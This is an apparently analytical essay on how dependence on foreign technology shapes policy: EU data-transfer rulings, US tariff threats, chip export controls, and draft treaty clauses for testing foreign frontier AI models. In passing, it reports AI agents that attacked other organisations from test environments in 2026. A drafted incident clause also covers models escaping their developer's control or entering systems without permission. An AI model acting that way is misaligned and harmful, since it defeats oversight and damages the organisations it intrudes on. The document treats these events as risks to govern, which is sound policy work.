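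The first two cases began with complaints by Max Schrems, an Austrian privacy campaigner, about Facebook's transfers of data to the United States. In 2015 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that "adequate" protection means protection essentially equivalent to the EU's. In 2020 it found that American surveillance law went beyond what was strictly necessary, and that the ombudsperson was not an independent court and could not bind the intelligence agencies.

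The United States conceded more each time. An executive order that President Biden signed in October 2022 requires surveillance to be necessary and proportionate, and Europeans can take complaints to a Data Protection Review Court whose rulings bind the agencies. But the executive branch created the court, so a president could abolish it without a vote in Congress. The Commission adopted the decision in July 2023, two months after the European Parliament asked it not to.

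Philippe Latombe, a French member of parliament, challenged the third decision, but the EU's General Court dismissed his case on 3 September 2025. The court assessed the decision on the facts of July 2023, so it did not have to rule on later changes. One came in January 2025, when the Trump administration removed three members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, the American body that reviews how the new safeguards work, leaving it without a quorum. Latombe appealed in October 2025 to the Court of Justice, which had annulled both earlier decisions. A company that depends on the framework should therefore check the state of the appeal and have another legal basis ready.

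In 2000 the Commission wanted to keep ordinary business data moving, such as payroll records and customer lists, and it would have had the same reason to renew its decision in 2016 and 2023 whoever owned the data centres. Europe's reliance on American cloud services is therefore not needed to explain the renewals, although Amazon, Microsoft and Google hold about 70% of the European cloud market and European providers about 15%, according to the market analysts Synergy Research Group. Nor can that reliance explain the first decision, because Amazon did not launch its cloud business until 2006.

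Cloud services also kept running after the annulments. For nearly three years after July 2020, companies sent data under standard contracts approved by the Commission, though these became steadily riskier to use. Austrian and French regulators found that websites using Google's visitor-tracking software were breaking the law, and in May 2023 the Irish regulator fined Meta €1.2 billion and ordered it to stop its transfers. The third decision came before Meta had to comply. Without it, regulators would soon have had to decide whether to enforce a ruling that, applied in full, made many American services unlawful in Europe.

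Reliance on these services probably explains why the Commission has always looked for a way to renew, and why it did not suspend the framework in 2025 when the oversight board stopped functioning. But the terms became stricter with each decision because the courts forced the change. The judges could hold to the standard partly because they did not have to find another supplier. A government that fears being too lenient with an indispensable outsider might therefore give the final decision to a body that does not buy from that outsider.

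### Tariff threats over Europe's digital rules

In February 2025 President Trump signed a memorandum threatening tariffs on countries whose digital taxes and regulations burden American companies. In August he threatened to restrict exports of American chips to those countries. In December the US trade representative's office named European companies, including SAP and Spotify, that could face restrictions in the United States. The same month, the State Department barred entry to Thierry Breton, the former European commissioner who had championed the EU's law on online platforms.

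Canada gave in to a US threat in 2025. On 27 June, President Trump broke off trade talks over Canada's tax on digital services. Canada, which sends about three quarters of its goods exports to the United States, dropped the tax two days later, just before the first payments were due, and the talks resumed.

The United States takes only about a fifth of the EU's goods exports, and the evidence there is much less clear.

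| What the EU did | Sign of American influence | Other explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Ruled out fees that large websites would pay to telecoms networks | Promise appears in the EU–US trade statement of August 2025 | Many member governments already opposed the fees |
| Left a digital levy out of its budget plan | Plan came 11 days before the trade deal | New EU-wide revenues need every government's consent |
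| Withdrew a proposal on liability for harm caused by AI | Announced as Vice-President Vance attacked EU rules in Paris | Governments and parliament were far from agreement |
| Postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems | American officials had criticised the Act | Technical standards were late, and European firms wanted a delay |
| Held back a fine on Google for a few days | Reports said the EU's trade commissioner had objected | None obvious |

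Only the promise on network fees is written into a trade document, and the EU may not have planned to introduce those fees anyway. The most important change in the table is the delay to the AI Act, which the Commission proposed in November 2025 and which has since become law. The postponed duties also apply to European companies, and the duties on general-purpose models, which fall most heavily on American laboratories, began on schedule. If the Commission had been trying to satisfy Washington, it would more likely have delayed the general-purpose duties.

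The EU also kept imposing fines. In April 2025 it fined Apple €500 million and Meta €200 million under its competition rules for digital markets. It fined Google €2.95 billion that September, and in December it fined X €120 million for breaching the platform law. The Apple and Meta fines were far below the legal maximum, and fear of retaliation may have been one reason. This cannot be confirmed from public records because the Commission does not publish the fines it considered and rejected.

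On this evidence, the threats affected the timing of some decisions and perhaps the size of some fines, but they have not made the EU repeal a major digital law. Their largest effect may be to discourage officials from opening investigations, which hardly anyone outside the Commission could detect.

### Why the Netherlands and Japan followed American controls

The Netherlands and Japan also make technology that other countries can't replace. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits on silicon, and it dominates the market for the previous generation. Tokyo Electron and other Japanese companies supply essential machines for later steps. In October 2022 the United States barred its own toolmakers from selling to China's advanced chip factories. Neither ally had to do the same. The Wassenaar Arrangement did not require controls on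 most of these tools, and it adopts new controls only by consensus of its members, which include Russia.

Japan and the Netherlands both followed the United States in restricting exports of chipmaking equipment. The three governments reached an understanding in January 2023 but did not publish it. Japan began requiring export licences for 23 types of equipment that July, and the Netherlands did the same for ASML's more advanced deep-ultraviolet machines in September. The Dutch government had never licensed the newest machines, which use extreme ultraviolet light, for export to China. Neither country's rules named China as the target.

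One reason was that ASML's machines contain American parts. ASML builds the machines in the Netherlands, but the light sources come from a company it owns in San Diego. The United States claims authority over foreign goods that contain enough American content or were made with certain American technology. For most goods going to China, the content threshold is 25% of the value. In October 2023, the United States cut it to zero for certain lithography machines bound for advanced Chinese factories, unless the exporting country controlled the machines itself. The change covered two older ASML models that the Dutch rules had left out. In September 2024, the Netherlands extended its own licensing to those two models, so ASML could again apply for licenses in The Hague. When the United States claimed authority over many more foreign-made tools that December, it exempted exports from the Netherlands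 and Japan.

The Dutch and Japanese governments could therefore either control the exports themselves or let Washington do it. American missile law similarly spares foreign companies whose governments already control the same items. The offer gave each government authority over its own industry, which both valued.

The extraterritorial rule cannot fully explain why Japan and the Netherlands acted, because they did so before Washington lowered the threshold to zero, although Washington could already have threatened to lower it. Both countries depend on the United States for their defence. Japan had its own worries about Chinese military power, and Dutch intelligence services had warned for years about Chinese theft of technology. These motives are hard to separate and probably reinforced one another. Threatening ASML's supply of parts would have been much riskier if the Dutch government had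 opposed the policy, because American chipmakers need ASML's machines too.

Compliance also cost less than expected, because Chinese factories bought the tools that remained legal. China's share of ASML's sales rose from about 14% in 2022 to more than a third in 2024. The allies' rules were narrower than Washington wanted and came later. A government that hopes to copy this success may not have the same advantages. The United States controlled parts that the toolmakers needed, shared much of the allies' fear of China, and could accept their national rules in place of its own.

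Countries that want to influence American AI developers have less leverage. Europe controls one input of comparable importance, because those developers need chips made with ASML's machines. But a Dutch embargo on chip tools would hit chipmakers in Taiwan and South Korea first and would invite Washington to withhold the American parts that ASML uses.

### Farrell and Newman's account

The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman explained this kind of power in *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019). Many economic networks develop a few central hubs, because each new user gains by joining where the others already are. A state with legal authority over a hub can collect information that passes through it, which Farrell and Newman call the *panopticon effect*, or shut others out, which they call the *chokepoint effect*.

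Farrell and Newman's main example is SWIFT, the Belgium-based messaging system through which banks arrange international payments. After the attacks of September 2001, the United States obtained SWIFT data to trace terrorist money. In 2012, SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks under American and European pressure. Farrell and Newman argue that a state that owns such a hub also needs domestic institutions that can use it, such as a treasury with power over banks or an export licensing office.

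The June suspension fits the chokepoint effect closely. The Commerce Department already had the licensing powers, and Anthropic ran the models on computers it could switch off. China's rare-earth rules combine the two effects, since licence applicants must describe their customers and what their products are used for. Chinese officials can learn from the applications which foreign factories would stop first without rare earths.

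The theory fits the other cases less well. In the dispute over Mythos 5.1, power came from denying information to others, whereas Farrell and Newman focused mainly on states that gather it. Tariffs work through the size of a market, and a country can impose them without controlling any hub. The Commission renewed its data decisions though Washington had not threatened to cut off Europe's cloud services, so dependence can influence a regulator even when nobody uses it as a weapon.

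Farrell and Newman also expected states harmed by a chokepoint to look for ways around it, which gives its owner a reason to use it sparingly. The June suspension lasted 18 days and prompted a public debate in Britain about relying on American models, so even a short and partly accidental use may speed up that search.

### Second suppliers

The most obvious remedy is a second supplier, which helps only if it is independent of the first at the stage where the first can cut off supply. China held back rare earths from Japan in 2010 during a dispute over islands that both countries claim. Japan then built stocks, found ways to use less and, in 2011, put $250 million into Lynas, an Australian mining company. China's share of Japan's rare-earth imports fell from about 90% to about 60%. But Suzuki still had to stop production in 2025, because China restricted the heavier elements, which Lynas had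 been sending there for separation.

A country usually needs several measures, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose it uses 100 tonnes of a metal each month and would need 24 months to replace a supplier that cut it off, leaving a shortfall of 2,400 tonnes. A stock worth six months' use would alone reduce the shortfall to 1,800 tonnes, and a second supplier already delivering 40 tonnes a month would alone reduce it to 1,440. With both, the shortfall would be 840 tonnes and would not begin for ten months, leaving time to negotiate.

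A country cannot stockpile a model that runs on its developer's computers, so the nearest equivalent is to hold a copy. Two specialists at the University of Surrey advise Britain to deploy frontier AI locally as protection against a "foreign kill switch", and they consider it nearly impossible to compete directly with the United States and China. The British government has put £1.6 billion into its own AI capabilities, most of it for hardware. Freely downloadable models also offer some protection, since no government can switch off a copied file. But many of the best are Chinese, so a country that adopts them may come to depend on China instead, at least for updates.

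A second supplier does not help solve the British testers' problem. If British hospitals and banks use an American model, tests on a French one will not reveal the American model's faults.

### Pooled demand and counter-leverage

A developer might give up a country that provides 3% of its revenue, but it would be more reluctant to lose ten such countries acting together. Buyers can also use joint commitments to create a new supplier. In July 2025 the US Defense Department guaranteed a minimum price to MP Materials, an American rare-earth company, and undertook to ensure that all the magnets from its planned factory would be bought for ten years. Without a price guarantee, a dominant supplier can bankrupt a new rival by selling at low prices for a while.

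Governments could pool their demand for evidence in the same way. Prime Minister Andy Burnham has offered the institute's expertise to other countries, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. If several governments relied on one set of tests, a developer would have to hand over its model only once and would lose the confidence of all of them by refusing. But Washington would also need to block only one agency. The group would need to agree how to respond to a refusal, for example by not buying the model until the tests are complete.

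Counter-leverage means being able to withhold something in return. The EU has had a law for this, the Anti-Coercion Instrument, since December 2023. If a weighted majority of member governments agrees that another country is using trade to force a change of policy, the EU can restrict that country's goods, services and investments, or its access to public contracts. By early 2026 the EU had not used the law. American cloud services would be an obvious target for retaliation, but Europeans would suffer at once if they lost them.

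Britain's gentler option is to offer the United States good test results, which the Americans would lose by keeping models from the British institute. The American government's testing body receives about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of the British institute's budget, according to WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). This incentive may have helped to end the dispute in October, though no official has said so. It would disappear if the United States funded its own testers properly.

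### Legal rights of access

A legal right to examine a model is more dependable than a company's goodwill. The EU's AI Act gives the Commission this right over models on the European market, and Britain would need legislation to get it. But the EU's right might not have given European officials access to Mythos 5.1 before it had customers in Europe, because Anthropic offered the model only to American organisations.

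A company could also face contradictory orders if the EU demanded a model and the US government forbade the company to hand it over. The company would probably obey the government that can arrest its executives. The EU's right to demand the model would then matter mainly as grounds for keeping it out of the European market, which again raises the question of whether Europe could tolerate going without it.

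The other route is an agreement with the government that controls the company. The Surrey specialists recommend that Britain negotiate guarantees of access with other governments and record the risk of losing it in national risk registers and procurement terms. With a guarantee, the American agencies would at least know that their own government had promised access, and a refusal would be a breach, which it is not now. Washington would almost certainly insist on an exception for national security, the reason it gave in June. Narayan seemed to accept that no arrangement was safe. Asked in October how long Britain's renewed access would last, he said that a country reliant on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

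## Drafting an arrangement for frontier AI

A written agreement with the country that controls a technology can settle in advance what each side gives and what happens if either stops, but it can't make access to the technology permanent. Four published proposals for governing advanced AI contain useful material for such an agreement, although they were written mainly for countries that would join.

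### How four proposals treat outsiders

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes that states create an International AI Organization that certifies countries rather than companies. The organization would check whether a country has adopted the common rules and can enforce them, and the country's own regulator would supervise its developers. This would keep foreign inspectors away from the trade secrets of the leading laboratories. Countries without a capable regulator could ask the organization to monitor their firms.

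Certified countries would ban imports of goods made using AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to export AI chips to those countries. Trager and colleagues suggest making these bans a condition of certification. Governments usually have to agree before they punish anyone, and each would rather let others do it. With this condition, punishment would be the default, and governments would have to agree to withhold it. The drawback is that if a few key markets left, others might follow and the stronger version of the agreement could collapse.

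As with goods cleaned with CFCs, customs officers would struggle to enforce the import ban on, for example, a pump that an uncertified model had helped to design. Trager and colleagues expect the bans to pass the World Trade Organization's test of necessity if they follow an international standard and reduce the risk. But the test also considers whether a less restrictive measure was reasonably available, and a ban on the pump seems hard to defend if members could have restricted the model itself.

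The plan does not need everyone to join at the start. GovAI's *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, a summary of the report, suggests "perhaps beginning with just a few major players". But a small group without the United States would have to refuse American goods made with American AI, which may soon be most American goods, and few governments would do that.

*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) puts more weight on rewards. Members would regulate their own frontier developers, share the benefits of AI with poorer members, and together stop non-members from getting the chips, cloud computing and model weights needed for dangerous systems. The benefits could include subsidised use of models, computing capacity or cash. O'Keefe warns that a country might take shared chips or weights and then leave, so it matters whether members can withdraw a benefit, as they can with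 a subscription but not with a downloaded model.

The United States and its democratic allies would start the scheme, because in 2024 they contributed more than 90% of the value of the chip supply chain. O'Keefe accepts that the scheme would be "seriously weakened" if China built an independent chip industry and stayed outside.

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) limits the incentive to chip access. An international agency would set safeguards, and a Secure Chips Agreement would let only compliant countries import large quantities of the most advanced chips. Only a few producers would have to take part at first: the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. A country could not avoid the safeguards by stockpiling chips, because new chips soon outperform old ones.

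Belfield thinks China would probably stay outside the agency because of its rivalry with the United States, its objections to existing chip controls, and Western fears of espionage. Under the agreement, China could still buy chips again if others could verify its safeguards. Belfield concedes that the plan gives outsiders a reason to smuggle chips, make their own, or find ways to train models with less computing. The plan depends on frontier models continuing to need enormous numbers of chips.

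The strictest draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that expects superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at every mental task) to cause human extinction if developers build it with anything like today's methods. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would prohibit training with more than 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the level at which the EU's AI Act presumes systemic risk. It would also require any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, to be kept in a monitored facility.

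The United States and China would form the first executive council, each with a veto. Countries outside the agreement could not normally buy AI chips or the machines for making them, though they might still rent monitored computing. Members could spy on them and, as a last resort, sabotage or bomb a project that seemed to be heading for superintelligence. Scher and colleagues justify this as self-defence. Members would promise one another not to treat such an attack as aggression, but the country under attack would have made no such promise. Attacking it would also be extremely dangerous if it had nuclear weapons.

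Scher and colleagues most directly address what happens if some powers don't join. They estimate that if only the United States stopped frontier AI development, it might have about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. If the United States and China both stopped but didn't enforce the halt elsewhere, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years.

| | Benefit offered | Penalty for outsiders | Who must join first | If the United States or China stays out |
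|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trager and colleagues | Trade with certified countries, help with monitoring | Import bans, possibly no chips | A few major players | Import bans become too costly for members to apply |
| O'Keefe | Shared models, computing or money | No chips, cloud computing or risky models | United States and democratic allies | No core without the United States; much weaker if China makes its own chips |
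| Belfield | Advanced chips | No large chip imports | A few chip-producing allies | Main supplier missing without the United States; plan expects China's absence |
| Scher and colleagues | Supervised chips, security | No chips, surveillance, possible attack | United States and China | The halt fails within months or a few years |

Some entries in the last column are inferences, since not all of the sources discuss an American refusal. Restricting access to chips is a good way to put pressure on a country that imports them, but a poor way to pressure the United States, whose companies design most of them. It will also become less effective against China if China's own chip industry improves.

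Nobody has tried any of these schemes for AI, so the arguments for them rely largely on examples from other industries. Trager and colleagues point out that civil aviation accidents fell from 41 in 1944, when governments founded the International Civil Aviation Organization, to 23 in 2019, although passenger numbers had grown many thousandfold. Aircraft also became much better in those 75 years, so the organization can't account for the whole improvement.

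### The channel between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China already have a modest arrangement. After a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, Washington announced on 25 September 2026 that the two countries would set up a channel for AI incidents and hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", Axios reported. China's statement the next day called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The Chinese name is broader and would allow for subjects that the American one seems to exclude, such as access to chips.

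The next exchange was due by November. Anyone planning to use the channel can check both governments' accounts of the 19 November Shenzhen meeting for a definition of an incident, a named contact on each side and a deadline for reporting. Without these, an official who learns that a model has escaped will not know whether to call or whom to call.

Exchanging testing practices would not make the dialogue a form of recognition, just as it would not for Britain and Norway. American officials might learn how their Chinese counterparts test models, but no Chinese model would become easier to sell in the United States. The exchange may still be a useful first step. Scher and colleagues expect a staged path that starts with transparency and confidence-building, because the political will for their full agreement does not exist.

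### Assumptions behind the draft

The clauses below are for a hypothetical case in which a group of governments (the members) has an agreement with a common testing standard, and another country (the host) will not join it. The host is home to a leading developer whose models the members buy and could not quickly replace. It has a competent testing institute, dislikes foreign inspectors, and would like its developer to avoid a separate test in every country.

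Each member signs the same text with the host. Each government still decides on recognition for itself, but the host can't easily get weaker terms from one member and then demand them from the rest. The numbers in the clauses are starting points for negotiation.

### Scope and evidence

> **Clause 1.** This arrangement covers every general-purpose model that a developer in the host country trains with more than 10²⁵ operations, and any smaller model that performs as well on the agreed tests. It applies from each model's first use inside the company. It does not cover models that the armed forces or intelligence services build for their own use.

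A threshold based only on computing would be simpler, because a developer knows before training whether a model will cross it, but it would soon miss dangerous models. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. A model as capable as one that needed 10²⁵ operations would need about 3.3 × 10²⁴ a year later, and would fall outside the clause. The performance test would cover that model, though there would be some disputes about which smaller models qualify.

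The arrangement has to cover internal use because the AI agents that attacked other organisations in the summer of 2026 did so from test environments. Leaving out military models creates a gap, since the host could move a troublesome project into its defence ministry, but the host would almost certainly refuse to sign if they were included. Members can reduce the gap by insisting that any military model later offered to civilian customers go through the full procedure.

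> **Clause 2.** The host's institute tests each covered model and gives the members its full results. The members' evaluators may repeat any test at a secure site in the host country, starting at least 30 days before the developer supplies the model to any customer. If members suspect a breach, the host admits inspectors within 72 hours. The host may refuse access for reasons of national security, but the refusal has the same consequences as any other.

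Members could accept the institute's reports, which would take far fewer resources. But they would then be relying on an account that might leave out something crucial, as European regulators were with the 737 MAX. At the other extreme, they could ask for a copy of the model's weights and test the model as often as they liked. The host would object, with some justification, that another copy would make the weights easier to steal.

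A formal qualification can help members a little in deciding whether the institute is competent. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), which rates countries' arrangements, counts it in a country's favour if its national accreditation body belongs to one of the international arrangements for mutual recognition of certificates. Membership suggests that the country knows how to supervise laboratories in general, but it doesn't show that any of those laboratories can find a hidden fault in a frontier model.

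The 72-hour limit is a compromise. The superintelligence draft allows 24 hours, but it requires the executive council's consensus for an inspection, so either the United States or China could block an inspection of itself. Slower inspections that the host can't veto are probably worth more. The two sides should agree on a list of inspectors when they sign. The host could strike names from it once a year, but not after an inspection has been called.

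The last sentence of the clause deals with national security, the reason a host is most likely to give. Every government will insist on an exception for it, and outsiders can rarely tell whether a particular claim is genuine. Under this wording they don't have to, because a host that claims the exception can keep its secret but the model won't be recognized.

### Benefits and updating

> **Clause 3.** Members accept the results of one joint test in place of their own tests, let public bodies buy recognised models, and share with the host everything they learn from testing. The host gives 180 days' notice before restricting any member's use of a recognised model. In an emergency the host may restrict use without notice, but the restriction ends after 14 days unless the host has shown members its evidence in confidence.

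Members accept the test results but still decide for themselves what result is good enough. The joint test is the benefit most likely to interest the developer. In the earlier model, compliance cost the technology holder 60 and recognition brought it only 10, so it would comply only to avoid an expected loss of at least 50. If losing public contracts would cost it 70, it would have to think the chance of losing them was above 71%. Now suppose five members would each have required a test costing it 8, and a single joint test costs it 12. That saves it 28 and raises the benefit from 10 to 38, so the chance needs to be above only 31%.

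The figures are invented, but the direction of the effect is right. If members offer a larger benefit, their threat can be enough even when the host only half believes it.

The main alternative is to exclude every unrecognised model from the market, which is close to what Trager and colleagues propose for goods. This threat would be a much stronger incentive if the host believed it. But the host, like the earlier technology holder, would expect members to back down, and once they had, it would take the other clauses less seriously too.

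The host's promise about supply addresses a problem that Anthropic's foreign customers faced in June 2026, when an American order gave no details of the danger and took effect the same day. A host may reject 180 days as too long. Members could accept 90 days, but only if they have worked out how long they would need to move hospitals and other essential services to another model.

> **Clause 4.** A new test takes effect 60 days after members publish it. If the host objects, it loses only the benefits that depend on that test. Members may put an urgent test into effect immediately for 30 days. The host may attend every technical meeting and propose changes, but may not vote.

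This notice period is shorter than the one suggested earlier for missile lists because AI can change a lot in six months. A fixed list of tests would suit the host better, but within a year every model might pass them. Fully automatic updates would avoid that, but a country that refuses to join is unlikely to accept them.

The provision for urgent tests follows the superintelligence draft, which lets the head of the technical body change a threshold immediately but requires the council's approval to keep the change beyond 30 days. Under the recognition arrangement, an urgent test would lapse unless members had also published it in the ordinary way.

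### Incidents and duration

> **Clause 5.** The host notifies members within 72 hours of learning that a covered model has been stolen, has escaped its developer's control, or has entered a computer system without permission. It sends a full report within 15 days. Members notify the host of the same kinds of events in their own countries. Prompt notice is not evidence of a breach.

An arrangement should require notice of incidents even when they cause no serious harm. If a model breaks into a server and does nothing there, its safeguards have still failed, and the next incident may do more damage. Limiting notice to serious harm would spare officials many false alarms, but the wider duty only takes more staff time and causes the developer some embarrassment.

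The final sentence is there because incidents are embarrassing to report. If every report risked the loss of recognition, the developer's lawyers would spend the 72 hours looking for reasons not to report. Members can still act on what they learn from the full report. They should keep the first notice confidential, since it may describe a weakness that other attackers could use before it is fixed.

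> **Clause 6.** This text remains in force for three years. Recognition of a model lasts six months, and members renew it only on new test results. A new or substantially retrained model needs its own recognition. Either side may withdraw from the text on six months' notice.

The duration of an agreement matters more for frontier AI than for most technical subjects because AI models are improving quickly. Britain's AI Security Institute estimated in May 2026, and Anthropic in June, that the length of task AI models can complete, measured by the time a skilled person would need, doubles about every four months.

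| Length of recognition | Doublings | Growth in task length |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 1 | 2 times |
| 6 months | 1.5 | 2.8 times |
| 12 months | 3 | 8 times |
| 24 months | 6 | 64 times |

Suppose members recognise a host's safeguards when its best model can do two days of skilled work unaided. If the trend holds, its best model a year later could do 16 days. Safeguards that relied on a person checking the result every two days would no longer cover what the model does in between. The estimate is sensitive to small changes in the doubling time (the institute's more exact figure of 4.2 months gives growth of about seven times in a year), and longer tasks are not always more dangerous. Still, if recognition lasted twelve months, members would be vouching for systems quite unlike those they had tested.

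Recognising each model separately solves part of this problem, because a new model can't inherit its predecessor's approval. But users find better ways to prompt an old model and connect it to new tools, and attackers find ways around its safeguards, so recognition expires even if the developer changes nothing.

An indefinite recognition that members could revoke would take less work and would suit companies that plan years ahead. But somebody would have to decide to end it, and European officials' handling of American data protection shows how reluctant a dependent government can be to do that. With a short term, the benefit ends unless the recognition is renewed. The extra work falls mainly on the evaluators. If a renewal takes them six weeks, each recognised model will occupy a team for about a quarter of the year, and a country with five such models will need more than one team.

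### Snapback and disputes

> **Clause 7.** If the host refuses access, misses an incident deadline or restricts supply without notice, the model concerned loses its benefits after seven days. Public bodies already using it may continue for 180 days. Two thirds of the members may postpone either step once, by 30 days. The host must still give evidence and report incidents for as long as anyone in a member country uses the model.

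The clause borrows the idea of making enforcement the default. A government that wants to spare the host has to persuade two thirds of the others, and can do so only once. Letting members decide case by case would be more flexible and would avoid a crisis over a report that arrived an hour late. But an ally of the host could then delay action for months by repeatedly asking for more meetings.

A failed safety test doesn't trigger the snapback, because of the risk of false alarms described earlier. It should lead to another test within 14 days, and to the loss of recognition only if the model fails again. A refusal of access is much less ambiguous, since it is clear whether the inspectors got in.

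The limit to one model and the 180 days for existing users keep the burden on members light enough for the threat to be believable. The last sentence of the clause avoids a weakness in India's nuclear agreement, under which losing fuel supplies might have given India grounds to end inspections. A host that has lost its benefits will have less reason to honour its remaining duties, but it would at least be breaking a clear promise if it ignored them.

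> **Clause 8.** Either side answers a written inquiry within five days. If they still disagree about a fact, three technical experts settle it within 21 days. None of the experts may work for a government or company that buys or sells covered models. Benefits continue during a dispute about a test result but stop during a dispute about access.

The superintelligence draft sets a period of five days, rather than the ten in the Chemical Weapons Convention, because digital events move faster. A joint committee of diplomats would be easier to agree on than independent experts, but it would deadlock whenever the host disagreed. A court would be more independent, but could take years, by which time the model would be obsolete.

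Experts without any connection to the industry may be scarce, so the two sides should choose a pool of perhaps a dozen before the first dispute. The experts decide only what happened. They might find that a model completed 14 of 20 simulated attacks. Each member's government then decides whether that is too dangerous for a hospital. The host is unlikely to accept the arrangement if three outside experts can make that decision.

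### A refused inspection

Suppose the developer finishes a new model and the members' evaluators arrive for their 30 days of testing. The host tells them that its security services must examine the model first, and gives no end date. A similar American request kept models from British testers in September 2026.

| Day | The host | The members |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Refuses access and cites national security | Send a written inquiry |
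| 5 | Offers its own institute's results | Accept them as information, not as a substitute for access |
| 7 | Complains that members are punishing a security measure | Stop public bodies from buying the new model |
| 30 | Lets the developer sell the model to private customers | Warn users that nobody outside the host country has tested it |
| 37 | Lobbies the members that want the model most | Vote on a postponement, if one has asked for it |

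The clauses work fairly well up to day 30. Members don't need to prove that the security claim is false, older models stay in use, and members can bear the burden of imposing the penalty. Members with a legal right to examine models on their market can also do so from the day of release, although the public will already have the model by then.

After that, the host's bargaining position probably improves with time. Suppose keeping public bodies away from the new model spares the members harm worth 30 but initially means a loss of 20. The loss grows by 5 a month as private firms move ahead with the better model. After two months it reaches 30, and the members no longer gain by holding out. They would do better to settle before then.

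The most likely settlement is that the host finishes its review within, say, three weeks, and the evaluators then have their full 30 days before any public body buys the model. The host loses little by agreeing if its review is genuine. If it refuses even this, members will have learned that it wants to choose which models they see, and they should be more suspicious of its earlier good results. A sensible change to the draft would be to include a 21-day limit on the host's security review from the start.

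### A threatened supply cut

In the harder test, a regulator in one member country opens a case against the developer for breaking a local law. The host announces that it will cut that country off from all the developer's models unless the regulator drops the case.

Clause 3 requires 180 days' notice. Suppose the country needs nine months to move its essential services elsewhere, and another supplier could meet 40% of its needs immediately. If it were cut off without notice, it would lose 60% of its supply for nine months, which equals 5.4 months of normal use. If it had six months' notice and started moving on the first day, the shortfall would last three months and equal 1.8 months of normal use. That would still be painful, but a government might choose to bear it.

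The host could ignore the notice period or call the dispute an emergency. The emergency provision would give it 14 days before it had to show evidence of danger, and a case before a foreign regulator is not such evidence. But the arrangement provides no way to switch the models back on.

Snapback is the wrong response to a threat to one member's supply. It would require public bodies in every member country to stop buying the models just when one country was about to lose them, so members would add to their own losses. The draft needs a separate sentence under which all members respond to such a threat by suspending the sharing of test results and incident reports. The host would then lose something it values, while the hospitals would keep running. Members would also lose some safety because the developer would learn of faults later, so they should keep warning it about anything immediately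 dangerous.

The host would probably next reassure the other members that their own supply is safe, and perhaps offer them earlier access to its next model. Some would be tempted to accept. Members could promise one another not to negotiate separately for the first 30 days and to share whatever spare computing and alternative models they have. A member that makes parts the host's chip industry needs could mention this privately. Using that leverage openly would make the host more likely to extend the cut to every member.

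I think the threatened government would keep the case open but postpone any penalty, while the host would delay the cut without withdrawing the threat. Both could say they had not backed down. The regulator would have lost some independence, and companies in every member country would start looking for a second supplier. Members that had found one before signing would find it much easier to let the regulator finish its work.
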